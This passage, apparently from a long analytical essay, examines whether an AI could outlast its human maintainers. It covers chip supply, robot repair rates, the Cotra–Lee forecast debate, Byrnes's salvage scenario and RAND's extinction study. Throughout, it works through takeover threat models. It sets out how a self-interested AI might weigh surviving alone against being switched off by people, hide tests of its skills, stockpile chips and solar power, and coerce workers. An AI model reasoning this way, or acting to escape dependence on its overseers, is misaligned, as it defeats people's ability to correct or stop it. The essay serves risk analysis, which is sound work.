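| 10 years | 1,024 | 101 | 11 |
| 20 years | About 1 million | 201 | 11 |

At first the missing 1% makes no difference. After that, the supply of chips limits growth, which is no longer exponential. The table assumes that chips last forever. If they last ten years, a supply of ten tonnes a year can keep only 100 factories running, and the 11 factories without deliveries all stop.

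To replace its chips without outside supply, the system would need a chip factory and a way to make parts for that factory's machines. Making the last 1% of the system's mass may therefore take more kinds of machine than making the other 99%.

Chips are light and therefore easy to store. The H100's processor chip weighs about 1.5 grams, so 100,000 of them weigh roughly 150 kilograms without their memory and packaging. An AI with a large enough stock could postpone the need for new chips for as long as the stored ones kept working.

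Designers of self-replicating space probes have made a similar compromise. In 2021 Olivia Borgue and Andreas Hein proposed a small probe, based on current and near-term technology, that could reproduce about 70% of its own mass. It would carry microchips and other complex electronics from Earth for all its copies, so the supply of these parts would limit the number of copies.

### A list of 21 technologies

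Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, tries to list everything that an AI would need to survive without people. The preprint names 21 technologies in five groups:

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Maintaining and copying hardware | 7 | Self-repair, spare parts, self-replication |
| Managing resources | 3 | Energy supply, obtaining materials |
| Recognition and sensing | 2 | Advanced sensors |
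| Learning and adaptation | 4 | Reinforcement learning |
| Communication and cooperation | 5 | Communication between AIs, ethical judgement |

The list includes three kinds of ethical ability, which a machine would not need just to keep running. Yamakawa drew it up in conversation with ChatGPT, then had versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini rate the difficulty of each technology from 1 to 5. The models gave separate ratings for an AI with full human support, with remote support, and with no support on Earth or in space.

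In four of the five runs, the technologies became harder as human help decreased, and they were hardest in space. Self-replication was among the most difficult. The second Gemini run reversed the order and rated most of the technologies at only 2.5 for an AI alone in space. Yamakawa looks for reasons why this might be right, such as plentiful sunlight and the absence of regulation, but also names the need for chip factories as an obstacle to self-replication. The simpler explanation is that the ratings are unreliable. (The preprint also dates every run to 19 July 2023, months before Google released Gemini.)

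Yamakawa concludes that full independence would probably take more than 100 years at the current level of technology. That figure comes from the rating scale given to the language models, not from an analysis of factories or robots. The scale defined level 5 as a problem that may take over a century to solve, so a rating of 5 became a forecast of more than a century. Yamakawa warns against trusting these predictions too much, and the ratings predate Meta's robot trials.

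## Whether reliability limits would stop an AI that had no human help

Several writers have argued directly about whether an AI could do without people, a question that difficulty ratings from language models can't settle. The oldest of these arguments is about software.

### Lanier's Windows crash

In his 2000 essay *One Half a Manifesto*, published on the website Edge, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier joked that if superintelligent robots were about to consume humanity, a Windows crash would probably save us. The robots would beg people to reboot them, knowing it would do no good.

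Lanier calls software brittle because it "breaks before it bends", so a small mistake can stop a whole program. Faster processors don't fix this, because programs grow to use up the extra speed, and larger programs contain more old code with more hidden incompatibilities. In 1990 his laptop took about an hour to index its files, and ten years later a far faster laptop took all night. Lanier blames some of this on programmers in a hurry, but adds that many of the same problems might arise even if machines wrote the code.

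The joke depends on the robots being unable to restart themselves. Large clusters already restart most of their jobs without people, and a restart clears many software faults. To do what Lanier describes, a bug would have to reach every copy of the AI and survive a restart, as the bug in Hewlett Packard Enterprise's storage drives did. Such bugs exist, but they account for a small part of software's brittleness. His complaint about growing programs also applies mainly to an AI that keeps adding to its software.

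Neural networks are also less brittle than the programs Lanier had in mind, since most single bit flips in a parameter barely change the output, but the code that runs the network is still ordinary software. Lanier gives good reasons to expect crashes, but not to expect them to be permanent.

### Would an AI that killed everyone doom itself?

AI Impacts bases its argument on supplies rather than software. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that the AI would then lose too, because nobody would run the power plants or make spare parts, and the engineers who knew how to make new GPUs would be dead. The AI would risk "murder-suicide", as the post calls it, if it killed everyone before it could replace them.

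The post answers four objections:

| Objection | AI Impacts' answer |
|---|---|
| The AI could work out how to do everything itself | It might, but it would be gambling its future on skills it had never tested |
| It could test the skills first | People would notice an AI making chips or running a grid much more easily than an AI lying about its goals |
| It could force or persuade skilled workers to help | It would need the cooperation of all the relevant people, who live all over the world |
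| It might not care whether it survives | An AI with long-term goals needs to survive to pursue them, and an AI without such goals has less reason to kill everyone |

A reader fairly objected that the post never considers the problem from the AI's side and so misses "obvious partial mitigations". An AI could switch off most of its servers and keep them as spares, run the rest at low power, and set up solar panels before the grid failed. These measures would not produce new chips, but together they could extend the AI's survival from days to years.

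The answer about testing also has a weakness, because the AI may not need to test its skills in secret. In her January 2026 post on self-sufficient AI, Cotra predicts that AI companies, chip factories and their equipment suppliers will race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it, because this will make production faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years. If she is right, companies would test the AI's skills openly and pay for the tests.

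Waiting is also risky for an AI that depends on people, because they might switch it off or replace it. An AI that cared only about surviving would compare its chance of surviving alone with its chance of surviving among people. If it put these chances at 5% and 50%, its dependence would deter it from going alone. At 60% and 50%, it would be safer alone, even though its survival would be far from certain. It could also wait until its chance of surviving alone improved, so dependence is more likely to delay such an AI than to stop it for good.

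### Ten years or fifty

Cotra's milestone depends on what companies build as well as on what AI can do. An AI might be able to run power plants, but if nobody had put it in charge of any, the grid might fail before it could build the robots it needed. The AI population would also have to keep growing, so it would need to find new materials when old sources ran out, cope with pollution from its own factories and prepare for rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

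She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She expects that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the AIs could probably carry on for centuries. The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026) reports that she wrote in a March 2026 post that she had underestimated AI's capabilities again, because her January predictions were already starting to come true. That is some evidence that AI is improving faster than she expected, but her ten-year forecast also depends on factories and robots.

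When Cotra and Lee debated the forecast, Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at under 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen.

Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world usually take longer to spread than people expect. Six years earlier, he had written about Starship's small delivery robots, which drove on pavements at four miles an hour and seemed ready to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects they needed too much repair and earned too little. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but predicting when it would reach 99.99% proved very hard.

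Lee expects humanoid robots to have the same trouble. A prototype might run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. Human hands also have a far better sense of touch than robot hands. Once a robot can do everything a person can, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to make 100 million to a billion of them cheaply enough.

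Cotra thinks that poor control holds back today's robots more than poor bodies do. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, which would become much more useful if better AI controlled them. She asked Lee whether one could simply extrapolate production growth once everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. He agreed that manufacturing growth is predictable once it has started.

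The table shows how long this growth would take from 10,000 robots in the first year, if none of them wore out.

| Robots needed | Production doubles every year | Production doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7 years | 11 years |
| 100 million | 13 years | 24 years |
| 1 billion | 17 years | 31 years |

Ten years of annual doubling would give about ten million robots. Cotra's forecast depends on useful robots arriving very soon, fast growth, and AIs that can manage with millions of robots instead of hundreds of millions. If Lee is right about the number of robots needed, even annual doubling would take 13 to 17 years, and he doesn't think the doubling has begun.

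### Robots that break every week

If production doubled every year and each robot lasted only a year, the AI would reach each total in the table about one year later, because at least half of all the robots ever made would be less than a year old. Once growth stopped, however, the factories would have to replace every robot each year.

The labour that repairs take is a bigger problem. Suppose that a robot works for T hours between breakdowns, and that each repair takes h hours of other robots' work, including the work of making the parts. The share of their working time left for everything else is:

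1 − h/T

If a robot breaks down every 100 working hours and another robot needs 10 hours to repair it, the robots can spend 90% of their time on other work. If a repair takes 80 hours, that falls to 20%. At 100 hours or more, they can do nothing except repair each other. A robot that breaks every week can therefore be useful if another robot can fix it in an afternoon. Lee similarly concedes that an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could get by with robots that broke down weekly and keep repairing or replacing them.

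Lee also doubts that AI would know enough to run chip factories. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and the textbooks, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know which settings prevent which problems on which machine. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then, and that a more capable AI could learn the rest by reading and experimenting. Lee isn't sure the training would be profitable, since chip factories have already automated most of their routine work. Cotra replies that the profit would come from building more factories, because demand for AI chips already strains TSMC's capacity.

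Lee's thought experiment fits the AI Impacts scenario better than it fits Cotra's milestone. A self-sufficient AI would already be running the factories when people disappeared, so it would not have to restart them.

### How many people an AI needs now

Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people. Lee agrees, but neither calculated the number, and Cotra would like somebody to map the whole production process and track how many people it needs each year. Since AI data centres employ few people, nearly all of these workers must be in power plants, mines, chip factories and their suppliers.

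Lee expects robots to take over 95 to 99% of many jobs and leave people to do the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot or repairing it. If 30 million people sustain AI today, automating 99% of their work would leave the equivalent of 300,000 full-time jobs, and automating 99.99% would leave 3,000. But more people would be needed, because the remaining tasks are spread around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for an hour a day, somebody has to live near it. Lee therefore thinks thousands of people would be far too few.

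These numbers apply to an AI population that keeps growing, or at least replaces its chips. A few copies that only had to last some years could manage with much less.

### Living on salvage

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes defended a much smaller starting point in an online discussion of one of his essays. In his scenario, everyone on Earth dies at once, leaving one AI as capable as John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots. Each time the robots salvage another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots also build more robots from scrap.

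Byrnes's opponent objected that the power plants would break down within weeks or months and the grid would collapse within days. Byrnes replied that he had included the solar panel for this reason. He thinks a resourceful engineer could keep a rooftop system working without the grid, using car batteries and parts from the system itself. The opponent then agreed that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild the supply chains, though slowly and painfully.

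Salvaged parts might last until the AI could make new ones. Byrnes estimates that solar panels last 30 years and cites reports of GPUs that have worked for decades. He expects the AI would keep its GPUs cool and free of dust, since it could not replace them with new ones at first. He also thinks it could find usable GPUs on most streets, and he guesses that large data centres hold hundreds of millions more. To make new chips, it could eventually use electron beams instead of ASML's machines.

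The robots are a weaker link. Suppose that each robot builds R working robots, on average, before it breaks down for good, and that building and breaking down both happen at random at constant rates. If R is 1 or less, the robots eventually die out. If R is greater than 1, the chance that a group of n robots dies out is:

(1/R)^n

| Robots each one builds before it breaks | Two robots at the start | Ten robots at the start |
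|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Certain to die out | Certain to die out |
| 1.2 | 69% die out | 16% die out |
| 3 | 11% die out | 0.002% die out |

A couple of accidents could end the project if it began with only two robots, but early accidents would hardly matter if it began with a hundred and each robot could build more than one replacement. No one knows whether any robot could do that from scrap. The robots Byrnes mentions, which students built for about $20,000, are clumsy. They can cook a meal when a person controls them, but building another robot is far harder.

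Another sceptic suspected that each generation of homemade robots would be less precise and reliable than the last. If R started at 3 and fell by 10% with each generation, it would drop below 1 after 11 generations, and the population would then shrink. But copies don't have to be worse than the originals, because engineers can make parts more accurate than the tools they start with. For example, they can make flat metal plates by grinding three rough ones against each other in turn. A robot builder would need to know such methods and measure its work carefully.

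### How many chips one copy needs

The salvage scenario also assumes that an AI as capable as a person can run on one chip. Byrnes defends this in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* by comparing computers with the brain. He estimates that the brain's synapses, the connections between its cells, carry a total of 10 trillion to 100 trillion signals a second. He therefore takes 100 trillion operations a second as a cautious upper limit on what the AI would need. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, performs 83 trillion operations a second.

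Byrnes argues that the brain holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, even though it has about 100 trillion synapses. That is 12.5 gigabytes, about half of what the gaming GPU can store, so memory would not be an obstacle on his estimate.

A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* accepted the estimate of the signals but objected to comparing the brain with a GPU. The brain uses only a few of its connections at any moment, while a GPU reaches its top speed by multiplying large blocks of numbers, so a GPU that imitated the brain might waste most of its capacity. A participant in another online discussion estimated that matching a brain would take 48 data-centre GPUs, or as many as 960 if memory were the limit. The language model GPT-3 needs 350 gigabytes for its parameters, more than four H100s can hold.

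These estimates lead to very different conclusions about an AI's survival. The table assumes that an AI has collected 1,000 GPUs and loses 9% of the remaining ones each year, the higher of the two rates from Meta's training jobs. It also assumes that robots can move working GPUs into working servers, and that solar panels produce 20% of their rated power on average.

| GPUs for one copy | Solar panels for one copy | Time until too few GPUs remain |
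|---|---|---|
| 1 gaming GPU | 11 square metres | 77 years |
| 8 (one server) | 250 square metres | 54 years |
| 48 | 1,500 square metres | 34 years |
| 960 | 30,000 square metres | 5 months |

The times in the first three rows are unrealistically long, because the GPUs would wear out and the batteries would need replacing. But they show how many failures a small AI could tolerate. If it started with 1,000 chips, an AI that needed only one gaming GPU could lose 999 of them and run on solar panels on the roof of one house, while an AI that needed 960 would stop after losing 41 and would need a solar farm.

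With a larger stock of 100,000 GPUs, the larger AI could run for about 50 years at the same failure rate. But it would need robots and power to collect them, and it would have to get through the first weeks after the grid failed. Byrnes's opponent expected the first dangerous AIs to need much more computing power than Byrnes expects, which explains part of their disagreement about how long an AI would depend on people. Nobody has built a human-level AI that fits on a gaming GPU, so Byrnes's estimate is still a prediction about future software.

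### Errors over centuries

An AI that could replace its parts might still have trouble over much longer periods. Remmelt Ellen, a coordinator of the training programme AI Safety Camp, has published several summaries of an argument by Forrest Landry. In *The Convergent Dynamic We Missed*, he calls it substrate-needs convergence:

1. Every part of a self-maintaining AI wears out, so the AI has to keep making replacements.
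2. The parts and software change over time, because production is never exact and the AI keeps learning.
3. Some changes happen to help the parts that carry them to last longer or multiply. These changes spread, as in natural selection.
4. The AI can remove only the harmful changes that it detects, so the undetected ones are left to spread.
5. The machines gradually reshape the environment to suit themselves. They can work at temperatures and pressures that would kill people, so the environment becomes deadly to humans.

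Ellen reports Landry's estimate that this would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in less than 500 years. He gives no calculation for that figure, but argues that selection among machines would be fast, partly because factories can copy hardware in days or months while people take decades to grow up. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of posts on the same theory, applies it only to machine systems that can fully sustain themselves, and concludes that the only safe choice is not to build them.

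This argument gives no reason to hope that accumulated errors would stop an AI. In Landry's account, the machines keep working even though people lose control of them.

One critic replied that an AI could prevent the drift by having its copies constantly check each other with checksums and shut down any that differed. This reply is convincing for stored data, because a 256-bit checksum has about 10^77 possible values. If a million randomly corrupted copies went through the check every second, one would pass about every 4 × 10^63 years.

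Ellen answers that these codes work for flipped bits but not for more complicated errors, such as a computer virus, a false belief in a neural network or an unexpected interaction between factories. In a discussion of *The Control Problem*, he accuses another critic of giving error correction "a magical quality". He is right that checksums have a narrow purpose, since they show that a file hasn't changed, not that it was correct to begin with. An AI that learns also has to change its own files, and a checksum can't show which changes are improvements.

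The AI could still limit the drift by periodically rebuilding its machines from a saved design. Suppose one machine in a million has a hidden change that makes it and its copies multiply 5% a year faster than the others. Without rebuilding, the changed machines would make up half the population after about 276 years. If the AI rebuilt every machine from the original design every 20 years, they would become only 2.7 times as common before being removed.

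This works only for designs that the AI can keep using. If a raw material ran out, the AI would have to change its machines, and Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency requires it to cope with such changes for as long as it grows. Whether the drift would eventually stop the AI depends on how often harmful changes arise and how many of them go unnoticed. Neither side has estimated those rates.

### The three premises in each case

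The claim that an AI could not outlast its maintainers rests on three premises: it needs very many components, many of them fail often, and only people can repair them. How much each premise matters depends on the kind of independence the AI has.

Frequent hardware failures do little harm to unattended software because technicians still replace the broken parts, so the AI only has to repair its own software. Even the best agents in the SREGym tests failed at some repairs, but separate copies and older versions would often keep the AI running. It would be more likely to stop because of an unpaid bill than because of a broken part.

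Unattended hardware by definition gets no repairs, but the number of components matters only if the AI needs all of them to keep working, and a trained model does not. How long it could run would usually depend on its power supply. It would lose power within days on the public grid, but with its own solar panels and batteries it might run for a decade or more if its cooling also lasted.

A self-sufficient AI would have more components than the argument usually includes, because mines, robots and chip factories would be part of the system. Many of them would fail every day. But quick repair can make a system of unreliable parts last hundreds of times as long, so whether reliability limits would stop such an AI depends almost entirely on whether machines could do the repairs. For now they can't, because nobody has a robot workforce that can maintain a chip factory alone. That could change,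 and even Lee's forecast implies an 80 to 90% chance that self-sufficient AI will exist eventually.

### A limit on survival is not a limit on harm

Component failures would limit how long an AI could run after people stopped helping it. That limit doesn't determine how much harm the AI could do before it stopped running, or while people were still helping.

The two limits are closely connected for the most extreme harm, human extinction. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, and two colleagues studied whether an AI could kill every human. He explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a disaster could destroy society and still leave many survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. The AI would have to keep acting against them after the people who ran its power plants had died. The RAND team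 therefore lists the ability to operate "without human maintainers", as quoted in The Sociable, among four things the AI would need. The others are the goal of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, and the ability to persuade or deceive people.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, replies in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI could take control without killing nearly so many people. It cites the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and after which the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered to Germany. The comparison is loose, since the Netherlands also faced an invading army, but conquerors usually want the people they conquer to keep working. An AI in that position would still have technicians, power stations and chip factories, and could take its time building replacements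 for them.

Cotra likewise thinks that AI systems could take over the world while they still depended on people for important physical tasks. She considers it a mistake to wait until AI is obviously self-sufficient before putting safety measures in place. An AI that needed tens of millions of workers would find it very difficult to coerce them or to hide the coercion, but one that needed only a few hundred or a few thousand might find enough who were willing or could be forced.

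Many people would also maintain a harmful AI without any pressure, because they would not know what it was doing. A technician who replaces a faulty memory module sees the same fault whatever program the server runs.

Dependence on humans also gives no protection against an AI that misjudges its own needs. AI Impacts assumes the AI would understand that killing people would be suicidal. A less capable system might disable the grid or cause some other disaster, and only afterwards discover that nobody was left to repair its servers. It would fail a few days later, after the damage was done.

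People can use an AI's dependence on human workers to stop it, but only if they notice the danger and act together. How long this would take also depends on which workers act. Grid operators could cut power to a data centre within minutes, although its generators would keep it running for a while and copies elsewhere would be unaffected. If chip makers stopped work, an AI that was already running might still have enough working chips for a decade or more.
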